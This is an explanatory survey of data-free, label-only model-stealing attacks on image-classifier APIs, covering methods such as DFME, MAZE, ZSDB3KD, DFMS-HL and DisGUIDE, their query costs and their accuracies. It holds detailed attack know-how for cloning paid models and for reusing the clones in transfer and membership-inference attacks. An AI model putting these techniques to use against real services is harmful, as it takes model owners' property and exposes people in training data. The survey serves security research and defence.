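# Data-free model stealing with labels only: how many queries an attacker needs

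## What is data-free model stealing with labels only, and how is success measured?

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a machine-learning model that one can use but cannot look inside. Companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer models through an application programming interface (API). Customers send inputs, receive predictions, and usually pay by the query. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that these interfaces pass only inputs and outputs and keep the architecture and parameters hidden. But the predictions carry information about the model, and an attacker who collects enough of them can train another model to give the same answers.

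Data-free model stealing with labels only gives the attacker the least to work with. Suppose a company sells an image classifier with ten classes: aeroplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A customer uploads a small colour picture and the API returns only the word "cat", with no probability, runner-up or explanation. The attacker knows what size of picture the API accepts and which ten labels it can return, but has none of the company's training pictures or any like them, so must create every input.

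The company's classifier is called the victim, and the attacker's model is called the clone (papers also call it the student, substitute or surrogate). A query is one input sent to the victim, which returns one output. That output can be a hard label, which names only the top class, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every class. The query budget is the total number of queries an attack may use, including those it needs to get started.

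### The attack loop

The attacker makes a batch of images, sends them to the victim, records the labels and trains the clone on the resulting pairs. The attacker then repeats this with new batches, usually made with help from the partly trained clone, until the query budget runs out.

Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, write the loop down as follows. A generator G, which is a network that turns random numbers into inputs, takes a random vector z and produces an image x = G(z). The victim V computes a score for each class but reveals only the class with the highest one:

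ŷ(x) = argmaxᵢ Vᵢ(x)

The clone C then learns by minimising the average cross-entropy between its own prediction and that label:

L_C = E_z [ CE(C(x), ŷ(x)) ]

With a hard label, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the clone assigns to the victim's answer. If the victim answers "cat" and the clone assigns "cat" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61, and at a probability of 0.9 it is 0.11. Because the attacker owns the clone, they can compute exactly how to change each of its weights to lower the loss, but nobody outside the company can do the same calculation on the victim.

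The generator comes from the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images. An attacker without real images can't train a discriminator this way, so some attacks drop it and train the generator on the clone's responses. In one version of their attack, Sanyal and colleagues kept the discriminator and used computer-drawn pictures of overlapping shapes on a plain background in place of real images.

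An attacker cannot send the victim every possible image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, which makes about 10^7398 different images. Sending random pixels failed in an early trial by Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They trained clones on the victim's answers to Gaussian noise, but the clones did not learn the task. The researchers thought this was probably because noise does not represent the inputs that the victim was built for.

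The attack uses the training step from knowledge distillation, an older technique in which an engineer trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", usually so that the student can run on cheaper hardware. The engineer normally has the teacher's weights and training data, but the attacker has neither. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions under which a distillation method also works for stealing: the student must learn from the teacher's outputs alone, and the teacher must already be trained.

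### What the attacker sees and what the attacker owns

Attacks differ mainly in how detailed the victim's answers are and what data the attacker starts with. Oliynyk and colleagues collected 97 papers on copying the behaviour of models, studied the 47 on image classifiers, and sorted attacks by both factors. Answers range from hard labels through soft labels to explanations, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction. The attacker's data falls into four levels: data from the victim's own distribution, other data from the same problem domain, data from outside that domain, and no real data. Most authors call the two middle levels proxy data, meaning real images from another source that the attacker uses in place of the victim's.

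The early attacks differ considerably on these scales. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, worked mostly with soft labels, because four of the five commercial and open-source services they examined returned confidence scores. Their simplest attack was on logistic regression, a model that turns an input x of d numbers into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x+β)), which can be rearranged as ln(p/(1−p)) = w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, w and β, and d + 1 random inputs are enough to solve for them. They also trained a digit classifier on Amazon's service and copied it with 650 queries, which cost seven cents in total. The copy matched the original on every input tested.

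The obvious remedy is to stop returning confidence scores, and Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this helps. They trained clones on labels alone, choosing inputs in three ways: uniformly at random, by searching along lines for places where the label changes, and in repeated rounds that targeted points where the current clone's predictions were least certain. For classifiers with a single straight boundary between two classes, the third method needed 827 queries on average to match the victim on over 99% of inputs. For small neural networks, the second and third methods did little better than random points. With 100 queries per network parameter, or 108,200 on average, the clones agreed with their victims on 99.16% of test inputs.

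Uniformly random points require no data, so this was already data-free stealing with labels only. But the victim networks were tiny. At 100 queries per parameter, 108,200 queries imply about 1,080 parameters, while image classifiers commonly have millions. The failed trial with Gaussian noise is evidence that the result would not carry over to the ten-class image API.

Papernot and colleagues attacked an image classifier with a little data to start from. Their victim was a network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service that returned only class labels. They had it trained on handwritten digits, and it reached 94.97% accuracy. The attack began with 150 images from the standard test set for the task or, in a separate trial, with 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. They trained a first clone on the victim's labels for these images. For each image x they then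 calculated how the clone's score for the victim's label would respond to each pixel, and made a new image by moving every pixel a small step λ in the direction of increase:

x′ = x + λ · sgn(J_C(x)[ŷ(x)])

Here J_C is the table of derivatives of the clone's outputs with respect to its inputs, and sgn keeps only their signs. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 drawings into 6,400 labelled images. The clone reached 81.20% accuracy when the collection started with test images and 67.00% when it started with drawings. In their overview of earlier work, Sanyal and colleagues classify this attack as using soft labels, but the original paper's threat model gives the attacker only labels.

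In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) gave the attacker plenty of images, but not the victim's training data. They queried victims with photographs from a different distribution and still obtained well-performing clones, even when the clone's architecture differed from the victim's. They estimated that a reasonable copy of an image-analysis API could cost as little as $30. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attacker in this method samples queries from ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, does not know what the victim's classes mean, and receives the complete probability vector for every image. The clone also starts from a publicly available pre-trained network. Oliynyk and colleagues count such networks as a separate form of attacker's knowledge, because their training data may resemble the victim's.

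| Attack | Victim's answer | Attacker's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, main attacks | Label and confidence values | Random or constructed points |
| Tramèr and colleagues, labels only | Label | Random or constructed points |
| Papernot and colleagues | Label | 100 drawings or 150 test images, then altered copies |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Probability for every class | Public photographs |
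| The ten-class image API | Label | Generated images only |

Papers on model stealing define "data-free" differently. Oliynyk and colleagues reserve it for attacks that use no real data to build the clone. Sanyal and colleagues also apply it to a version of their attack that uses real photographs unrelated to the victim's task, reasoning that the attacker still lacks the victim's data.

### What a clone is for

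Tramèr and colleagues describe the most direct motive for stealing a model, which is to avoid paying for its predictions. In one test on BigML, a service that let model owners charge others for predictions, they recovered a credit-scoring decision tree exactly with 1,150 queries. Anyone who needed more predictions than that would have saved money by stealing the tree. The attack relied on the service returning confidence values and accepting incomplete inputs. For neural networks that returned only labels, the researchers were unsure that stealing the model would save money.

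An attacker can also sell the clone. Orekondy and colleagues define the attacker's aim as a model that performs competitively with the victim model on the same task. The owner may have little recourse, because current law protects models as trade secrets, which lose that protection once leaked, as Oliynyk and colleagues explain.

Other attackers want the clone for a transfer attack, in which they alter an input until it fools the clone and then use it against the victim. The clone lets them calculate which small change to the pixels does most damage and test any number of candidates without querying the victim. When Papernot and colleagues altered digits, the MetaMind network misread 84.24% of those prepared on the better clone and 78.72% of those prepared on the clone built from drawings, even though the second clone was wrong about a third of the time. Similarly, altered traffic signs from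 a clone with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two clones with 71.42%. The clone's architecture had more influence than the researchers suggest when they describe its effect as limited. Across the nine architectures they tried on digits, the share of altered images that fooled the victim ranged from 43.48% to 75.74%.

Clones can expose the people in the training data too. Membership inference is an attack that tries to establish whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was among the data on which a model was trained. When a victim returns only labels, the usual method alters the record repeatedly until the label changes, which can take about 10,000 queries for each record. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *LoMime*, pay for a clone once and then run these tests on the clone, where they cost nothing. Their smallest victim was a network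 with 30 classes trained on 1,600 records of people's locations. The results improved with the budget:

| Queries to the victim | Agreement of clone and victim | Membership guesses correct, using the clone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.4% | 59.7% |
| 10,000 | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| 100,000 | 91.3% | 88.3% |

The same test was right 88.7% of the time when run on the victim itself. With the usual method, the largest budget in the table would have covered only about ten records. The experiment favoured the attacker in two ways. Oksuz and colleagues deliberately overfitted their victims, which makes members easier to recognise, and they started the clone from a set of auxiliary records about a tenth the size of the training set. Because it uses those records, the attack is labels-only but not strictly data-free.

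*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) adds model inversion, the reconstruction of training data from a model's outputs, to the list. A few attacks try to recover the victim's exact weights rather than just copy its behaviour, which is a separate problem with its own query counts.

### Test sets and measures

Researchers do not usually attack a company's model. They train a victim themselves on a public dataset, hide it behind a simulated API, and score the clone on images set aside for the purpose. Four datasets recur:

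- MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, in greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels in size.
- SVHN has colour photographs of house-number digits taken from Google Street View, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, also 32 by 32, in the ten classes of the example API.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of photographs, spread over 100 classes.

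A data-free attacker can compare the clone with the victim on generated inputs, but never sees the test images and so cannot tell how well the clone would do on real photographs.

Accuracy is the share of real test inputs that the clone labels correctly. For N test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ:

accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where C(xᵢ) now stands for the clone's top label, and 1[·] equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Agreement, which papers also call fidelity or consistency, replaces the true label with the victim's:

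agreement = (1/N) Σ 1[C(xᵢ) = ŷ(xᵢ)]

Copying the victim's mistakes raises a clone's agreement with the victim but lowers its accuracy. Someone who wants a working product cares about accuracy, while membership inference and transfer attacks need a clone that resembles the victim, mistakes included. Neither agreement nor accuracy directly measures the success of a transfer attack, so the altered inputs that fool both the clone and the victim must be counted separately.

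If a paper reports only accuracy, we can still bound the agreement. If the victim is right on a share a of the test images and the clone on a share b, they are both right, and so agree, on at least a + b − 1 of the images. Exactly one of them is right on at least |a − b| of the images, and there they disagree. With a victim at 95% and a clone at 80%, agreement on those images is between 75% and 85%.

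Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it, so an agreement figure means little unless those inputs are known. Tramèr and colleagues found that their cloned neural networks agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test data and 98.24% of points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. The gap can be far larger for an image classifier, because almost all of its input space looks like static, and the clone may classify those inputs quite differently from the original model.

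Part of any agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing two human raters, takes the luck out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each class, the share of inputs that the victim assigns to it is multiplied by the share that the clone assigns to it, and p_e is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

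With ten balanced classes, each class contributes 0.1 × 0.1 to p_e, the agreement expected by chance, so p_e is 0.1. A clone that agrees with the victim on 45.5% of the images then has a kappa of (0.455 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 0.39. With 100 balanced classes, the same 45.5% gives a kappa of about 0.45, because chance matches are rarer.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when some labels are much more common than others, as can easily happen with generated images. Suppose the victim labels 80% of an attacker's inputs "cat" and the clone labels all of them "cat". They agree on 80% of the inputs, but chance agreement is also 80%, so kappa is zero.

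## Why does a bare label make each query worth so little?

An attacker with no data has to choose which images to send to the victim. MAZE and DFME, which *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) describes as the first solutions to this problem, train a generator to make images on which the clone and the victim differ. Training the generator requires measuring how the victim's probabilities shift when an image changes slightly. A bare label almost never changes with such a small shift, so most of these queries reveal nothing. An early label-only method, ZSDB3KD, reportedly took about 4 billion queries and still produced a poor clone.

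### Training a generator to find disagreement

In both attacks, the attacker trains the clone C to reduce its disagreement with the victim V and trains the generator G to make images that increase it:

min_C max_G E_z [ L(V(G(z)), C(G(z))) ]

The loss L measures how much the clone and the victim disagree. *MAZE* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020) used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ Vᵢ log(Vᵢ/Cᵢ), which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME; Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020) found that the gradients of this loss fade as the clone approaches the victim, and instead compared logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. An attacker can approximate the victim's logits by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of the logarithms. Comparing logits raised clone accuracy on CIFAR-10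 from 76.7% to 88.1%.

To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the loss responds to each of the generator's weights θ_G. The chain rule splits this into two factors:

∂L/∂θ_G = ∂L/∂x · ∂x/∂θ_G

The attacker owns the generator, so it can compute ∂x/∂θ_G, the effect of the generator's weights on the image, without any queries. But ∂L/∂x, the effect of each pixel on the loss, depends partly on the victim's weights, which the attacker cannot see.

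Both attacks estimate ∂L/∂x by trial, a technique called zeroth-order gradient estimation. The attacker queries the victim with an image x, moves the image a small distance ε in a random direction u, queries again and compares the losses. Averaging over m directions gives the finite-difference formula:

∇ₓL(x) ≈ (1/m) Σᵢ d · [L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)] / ε · uᵢ

Here d is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and each uᵢ has length 1. Both attacks use ε = 0.001. Applying the same method directly to the generator's weights would have taken far more queries, because there are millions of weights.

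### What the estimate costs

Each image needs one query for x and one for each direction, so m + 1 in all. For a batch of 256 images with m = 10, a single generator step costs 256 × 11 = 2,816 queries, and the clone does not train on any of them. Training the clone needs further queries, one for each image. If each round has N_G generator steps and N_C clone steps on batches of B images, the round costs:

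B × [N_G(m + 1) + N_C]

Both attacks used one generator step and five clone steps per round, but chose different batch sizes and numbers of directions.

| Attack | Images per batch | Directions (m) | Queries for the generator | Queries for the clone | Total per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 128 | 10 | 1,408 | 640 | 2,048 |
| DFME | 256 | 1 | 512 | 1,280 | 1,792 |

MAZE therefore uses 69% of its queries to train the generator, and DFME uses 29%. DFME makes 1,792 queries a round, so 20 million queries allow about 11,000 rounds.

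DFME works with one random direction, even though a random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the true gradient and so gives a very inaccurate estimate. The formula multiplies the direction by the measured change in the loss, which reverses the estimate if the loss fell. The estimate therefore nearly always has some component in the direction that increases disagreement. Truong and colleagues tested how much this matters by reversing the estimate at random half of the time. The clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 then never rose above 20%.

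The two groups disagree about how many directions are best. Truong and colleagues needed 10.04 million queries to reach 85% accuracy with one direction and 20 million with ten. Kariyappa and colleagues fixed the budget at 20 million queries on the same dataset and got their best clone with ten directions and worse clones with fewer.

### Results with soft labels

Later papers, such as the one by Sanyal and colleagues, usually quote accuracies of 88.1% for DFME and 45.6% for MAZE, both after 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 victim with 95.5% accuracy. But the MAZE figure comes from the DFME team's attempt to reproduce the attack from its published description, after the MAZE team declined to share its code. The original MAZE result is almost twice as high, although it took more queries and used a different victim. All accuracies below are for real CIFAR-10 test images.

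| Attack | Who ran it | Queries | Victim | Clone | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFME | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | ResNet-18 | 88.1% |
| MAZE | Truong and colleagues | 20 million | ResNet-34, 95.5% | ResNet-18 | 45.6% |
| MAZE | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | ResNet-20, 92.26% | 22-layer Wide ResNet | 89.85% |

The 45.6% figure is better evidence that MAZE is hard to reproduce than that it performs badly. Truong and colleagues also warn that their own query budgets don't count the queries used to choose settings, and that accuracy can be sensitive to those settings.

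On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, DFME needed only 2 million queries to reach 95.2% accuracy against a 96.2% victim. But the SVHN victim is fairly easy to copy, since a clone trained on its probabilities for random noise alone reached 84.1%. On CIFAR-10, training on random noise gave 10.0%, no better than guessing. The generator therefore matters far more for CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles than for digits.

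### Why finite differences fail on labels

Suppose the victim assigns "cat" a probability of 0.6200 for one image and 0.6203 after a small change to that image. An attacker who sees these probabilities knows that the change made the image slightly more cat-like. With labels only, the attacker gets "cat" both times and can't tell whether the change raised or lowered the probability.

The measured loss may still change, because the clone's output changes between the two images. But the attacker owns the clone and could have calculated that change without querying the victim. The queries were meant to measure the victim's contribution, which is zero unless the step crosses a decision boundary, where the top label changes.

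A step of length 0.001 very rarely changes the label, because the image must already lie within 0.001 of a boundary. Spread over 3,072 values, the step typically changes each one by about 0.00002. On the scale from −1 to 1 that these attacks use, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.008 apart. Rounding to those levels would erase the step from nearly every pixel, so the method assumes an API that accepts unrounded values, even when the API returns probabilities.

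Crossing a boundary does not give a useful gradient either. The formula multiplies the jump in the loss by d/ε, or about 3 million, so the estimate is almost always zero and occasionally enormous. A larger ε would cross boundaries more often, but it would compare two quite different images and no longer measure the slope at x. The random-reversal experiment suggests that this badly damages the attack, because DFME tolerates a very inaccurate gradient only if its sign is right, and two identical labels give an estimate of zero, which has no sign.

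DFME's preferred loss also becomes unusable because the attacker can't recover the victim's logits. A hard label amounts to a probability of 1 for one class and 0 for the other nine, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Each answer also provides less information for training the clone. One of ten labels can carry at most about 3.3 bits, and it doesn't show that "dog" was a close second.

Kariyappa and colleagues proposed hard labels as a natural defence against their own attack. They expected this defence to make gradient estimation harder, "although not necessarily impossible", and cited methods for fooling classifiers that return only labels. Those methods search for the decision boundary, where a small step changes the label.

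### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, used the same idea to copy a classifier. The method, ZSDB3KD, assumes that the victim would give a fairly high dog probability to a cat picture close to the boundary with "dog". An attacker can therefore rebuild an approximate soft label by measuring the picture's distances to all the boundaries. The same measurements help turn random noise into more useful images.

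For an image that starts as noise and that the victim labels "cat", the procedure runs as follows:

1. **Find a boundary.** The attacker takes other noise images with different labels and draws a line from the cat image to each. Somewhere along each line the label stops being "cat". The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change and repeats. Twenty queries narrow the location by a factor of about a million.

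2. **Find which way the boundary faces.** From the boundary point, the attacker takes Q small steps in random directions u_q, with Q set to 200. Each step scores s_q = +1 if it leaves the cat region and −1 if it stays inside. The average g = (1/Q) Σ s_q u_q points roughly straight out of the region.

3. **Look for a nearer boundary point.** The attacker steps outwards along g and searches back towards the image, which usually finds a boundary point closer to it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the distance stops shrinking or the search has used 5,000 queries.

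4. **Move the image away.** The attacker shifts the image in the direction −g, deeper into the cat region, and starts again from the boundary search. Wang did this for up to 100 rounds on CIFAR-10.

5. **Build the soft label.** The attacker measures the finished image's distance to the boundary with each of the other nine classes and converts the distances into probabilities.

Step 2 succeeds where finite differences fail because it starts on the boundary, where about half of the random steps change the label. The attacker can therefore learn a direction from the answers, but must first use queries to find the boundary, and then 200 more to learn the direction at a single point.

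Moving images away from the boundary is meant to make them resemble the training data. Wang reasons that training pushes boundaries away from the training images, while random noise tends to lie close to the boundaries. On MNIST, moving noise away from the boundary gradually turned it into recognisable digits.

In the conversion in step 5, rₙ is the distance to class n, and S is the sum of 1/rₙ over every class except the victim's label. The victim's label receives a score of 1/S, and each other class receives 1/(rₙS²). For example, if a cat image has only two alternatives, "dog" at distance 2 and "truck" at distance 4, then S is 0.75 and the scores are 1.33 for cat, 0.89 for dog and 0.44 for truck. Dividing these by 0.3, the setting in Wang's experiments, and applying the usual conversion from scores to probabilities gives 78% cat, 18% dog and 4% truck. Doubling both distances would raise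 the cat probability to 95%.

### What ZSDB3KD achieved and what it cost

Wang first tested the rebuilt labels on real CIFAR-10 training images, using an AlexNet victim with 79.30% accuracy and a clone with half as many filters in each layer. The clone reached 78.30%, compared with 77.81% for an identical network trained on the victim's actual probabilities and 77.28% for one trained without the victim. These differences are small, but the rebuilt labels did no worse than the actual probabilities. A simpler version that stopped after the boundary search, at around 100 queries, reached 77.92%.

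Accuracy fell sharply without the training images. With the same victim and clone architectures, ZSDB3KD reached 59.46%. Without cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the generated images, it reached only 37.58%. Training on plain noise gave 13.53% with labels and 14.79% with the victim's probabilities, so the extra information in the probabilities helped little when the images were poor. The method did much better on handwritten digits, where the clone reached 96.54%, compared with the victim's 99.33%.

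Wang does not report the total number of queries. The widely repeated figure of 4,000 million comes from Sanyal and colleagues, who do not show how they calculated it. Wang generated 8,000 images for each of ten classes, so 4,000 million queries would be 50,000 per image, or ten full searches of 5,000 queries. But if each of the 100 rounds in step 4 used its full 5,000 queries, making the images alone would take 40,000 million. The published settings are too ambiguous to show which reading is right, so 4,000 million is best treated as a rough order of magnitude.

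Sanyal and colleagues also report a clone accuracy of 50.18% for ZSDB3KD against a ResNet-18 victim with 93.65% accuracy. Wang tested the data-free version only on AlexNet and a small digit network, so Sanyal and colleagues presumably ran this experiment themselves. If the result is right, the modest accuracy of Wang's victim did not limit the clone's accuracy, since a much better victim produced a worse clone. ZSDB3KD used about 200 times as many queries as DFME and produced a far less accurate copy, although the victims and clones differed.

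### When the API also returns a gradient

Some services explain their predictions by showing which pixels mattered. The simplest such explanation, Vanilla Gradient, is the derivative of each class probability with respect to each pixel. For the ten-class image API, each query would return 30,720 of these derivatives, including the information about the victim that MAZE and DFME have to estimate. *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) cites Google Cloud as a provider of gradient-based explanations.

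Their attack puts the returned gradient directly into the chain rule. It needs no test directions, so each round uses B × (N_G + N_C) queries. With the usual settings, that is six-sevenths as many as a DFME round and three-eighths as many as a MAZE round. The saving over DFME is small because DFME uses only one test direction. Any larger gain must come from replacing a crude estimate with the exact gradient.

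The gain appears considerable. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) report that MEGEX reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.5 million queries, while a rerun of DFME needed 20 million for a similar result. Miura and colleagues report that with 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 92.3% and their rerun of DFME reached 80.6%. But the original DFME paper reported 88.1%, which would cut the advantage from about 12 percentage points to about 4. Miura and colleagues also restarted any run that was still below 40% accuracy after 10 million queries, which an attacker without test images could not do.

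Kariyappa and colleagues had earlier used white-box access to the victim to give MAZE exact gradients. This improved accuracy by only 3.8% on average at reduced query budgets and made a negligible difference at 30 million queries. MAZE averages its gradient estimates over ten directions while DFME uses one, so exact gradients probably helped MAZE less than they would help DFME.

Milli and colleagues, as cited by Oksuz and colleagues, needed 1,000 label queries to copy an MNIST classifier to 95% accuracy, but only 10 gradient queries. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model.

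MEGEX's formulas use the victim's probabilities as well as its gradients, so the method doesn't help an attacker when the API returns only a label such as "cat". To avoid this problem, Sanyal and colleagues later replaced the victim's gradients with the clone's, which require no queries.

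## How did attacks get from billions of queries to millions?

Attackers reduced the number of queries by training the generator without querying the victim. In DFMS-HL, the 2022 attack by Sanyal and colleagues, the attacker trains the generator with the clone's gradients, which require no queries, and sends the victim only the images that the clone will train on. ZSDB3KD used roughly 4 billion queries to prepare 80,000 images, while DFMS-HL labels about 8 million images with one query each. Two attacks from 2023, DisGUIDE and Dual Students, added a second clone and trained the generator to make images on which the two clones disagree.

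*MEGA* (Hong, Huang and Chen, 2022), posted a few months before the DFMS-HL conference paper, also updates its generator using only the clone's gradients and works when the victim returns only labels.

### The clone's gradients in place of the victim's

An experiment with DFME, the finite-difference attack, suggests why the clone's gradients are useful. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* reports that DFME, with a different loss function, still reached 68.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using labels only and 20 million queries. That is about 20 percentage points below its accuracy with probabilities, but far better than guessing. With labels only, nearly all the changes in loss that DFME measures come from the clone, so the attack was probably using its queries to follow a rough estimate of the clone's gradient.

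In DFMS-HL the attacker calculates that gradient exactly, without queries, because neither of the two parts of the generator's loss involves the victim. The clone still trains with the cross-entropy loss L_C, and the attacker queries the victim only to label the images for this training.

The adversarial loss keeps the generated images close to a reference collection. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image comes from that collection:

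min_G max_D E_x [ log D(x) ] + E_z [ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

The first average is over reference images x, and the second is over generated images. The generator affects only the second, which gets smaller as the discriminator mistakes more generated images for reference images.

The class-diversity loss spreads the images over the classes. Sanyal and colleagues found that without it, their generator produced very few images in three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (cars, deer and frogs in the dataset's usual numbering). This imbalance is especially harmful with hard labels, because an attacker who sees only labels has to learn what a frog is from images that the victim labels "frog", whereas a probability vector for a picture of a cat also gives a little information about frogs.

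For a batch of N images, let αⱼ be the average probability that the clone assigns to class j:

αⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ Cⱼ(xᵢ)

L_div = Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

This is the negative entropy of the averages. If the clone gives "cat" a probability of 1 for every image, the loss is 0. If it gives "cat" a probability of 1 for half the batch and "dog" a probability of 1 for the other half, the loss is −0.69. The loss reaches its minimum of −2.30 when the averages are equal for all ten classes. The generator minimises the second term of the adversarial loss plus λ × L_div, with λ set to 500 for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100.

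Ideally the averages would come from the victim's probabilities, because the attacker wants images that the victim sorts into ten equal groups. The attacker uses the clone's probabilities instead, and how well they work depends on how closely the clone matches the victim. Equal averages also don't guarantee ten kinds of image. The loss is lowest for a batch of clear examples from every class, but it is just as low for a batch in which the clone gives every image a 10% probability for each class.

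### From drawn shapes to a clone

The reference collection can be real photographs, but the data-free version uses 50,000 computer-generated drawings. A program places triangles, rectangles, ellipses and circles of random size at random positions on a plain background, then blurs the picture and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. Half the drawings contain large overlapping shapes and half contain small ones. The main experiments use the drawings in greyscale.

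The attack then runs in five stages:

1. **Train a first generator.** The attacker trains an ordinary GAN on the drawings, without any queries.

2. **Train a first clone.** The attacker mixes drawings with images from the GAN, asks the victim for 50,000 labels and trains a clone on them.

3. **Balance the generator.** The attacker holds this clone fixed and trains the generator further with the adversarial and class-diversity losses, again without queries.

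4. **Start a new clone.** The attacker trains another clone from scratch on images from the balanced generator, which takes 50,000 more queries.

5. **Alternate.** The attacker updates the generator and discriminator once, then labels a new batch of images and updates the clone once. These two steps repeat until the budget runs out.

One epoch of the last stage uses as many queries as there are images in the reference collection, N_P. With E epochs, the total is:

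total queries = 2 × 50,000 + E × N_P

The drawings give N_P = 50,000, so 150 epochs take 7.5 million queries. The two starting clones account for 1.3% of the attack's total of 7.6 million.

### Results with drawings as the only images

The accuracies below were measured on real test images. The last column gives ZSDB3KD's accuracy against a victim with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy.

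| Dataset | Victim | Clone | Queries | DFMS-HL | ZSDB3KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, 95.59% | ResNet-18 | 8 million | 84.51% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, 93.83% | ResNet-18 | 8 million | 85.92% | 50.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, 80.18% | Half-width AlexNet | 8 million | 67.03% | 59.46% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, 78.52% | ResNet-18 | 10 million | 43.56% | not reported |

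For the ResNet-34 victim, these accuracies imply that the clone and victim agree on between 80.1% and 88.9% of the test images. When Sanyal and colleagues gave the attacker probabilities and 20 million queries, the clone reached 91.24% accuracy. Hiding the probabilities therefore lowers the clone's accuracy by at most about 7 points, and part of that difference may come from using fewer queries.

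The improvement over ZSDB3KD is largest for the ResNet victim, at more than 35 points, and much smaller for AlexNet. Accuracy is far lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but 43.56% is still well above the 1% expected from guessing.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately on the AlexNet victim. The class-diversity loss added about 6 points of accuracy. The discriminator mattered more, since stopping its updates reduced accuracy from 67.03% to 57.06% and the generated images degenerated. Accuracy levelled off within 8 million queries, probably because of the limits of the generated images, which an attacker could not overcome by labelling more of them. The clone's size doesn't explain the plateau, because a half-width AlexNet trained on real CIFAR-10 images reached more than 77% in Wang's earlier experiments.

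The choice of drawings matters even more. Against a ResNet-18 victim, the clone reached 80.34% with large shapes only, 56.30% with small shapes only and 85.92% with both. An attacker without test images would have to guess which drawings to use, and a bad guess could lower the clone's score by almost 30 points.

### Two clones that disagree

The generator in DFMS-HL is trained to produce images that resemble the drawings and cover all the classes. It isn't trained to find images that the clone gets wrong, so many queries may return a label that the clone already predicts correctly. MAZE and DFME targeted the clone's mistakes, but they needed the victim's gradients to do so.

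*DisGUIDE* (Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues, 2023) and *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* solve this problem in nearly the same way. The attacker trains two clones from different random weights on the same images and labels, so the second clone adds computation but no queries. The generator then learns to make images on which the clones give different answers.

Suppose one clone labels an image "cat" and the other labels it "dog". The victim can agree with at most one of them. If it returns "cat", the second clone has a mistake to correct, and if it returns "frog", both do. The Dual Students paper expresses this with the triangle inequality, which holds for any victim output V(x):

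‖C₁(x) − C₂(x)‖ ≤ ‖C₁(x) − V(x)‖ + ‖C₂(x) − V(x)‖

The left side is the disagreement between the two clones, and the right side is their combined error. The attacker can't calculate the combined error before querying, but can calculate and differentiate the disagreement exactly. A large disagreement guarantees a combined error at least as large.

Agreement between the clones does not guarantee that they match the victim. If both clones label a picture "cat" and the victim labels it "frog", the clones' disagreement is zero, so training does not push the generator to make more pictures like it. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the clones could get stuck agreeing on wrong answers. They didn't see this in their experiments, and suggest retraining as a remedy.

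The Dual Students generator maximises the sum of the absolute differences between the two clones' outputs:

max_G ‖C₁(G(z)) − C₂(G(z))‖₁

DisGUIDE uses the standard deviation, s, of the probabilities that the clones assign to each class k for each image xᵢ. Apart from a constant factor, its disagreement loss is:

L_D = −Σᵢ Σₖ s(C₁ₖ(xᵢ), C₂ₖ(xᵢ))

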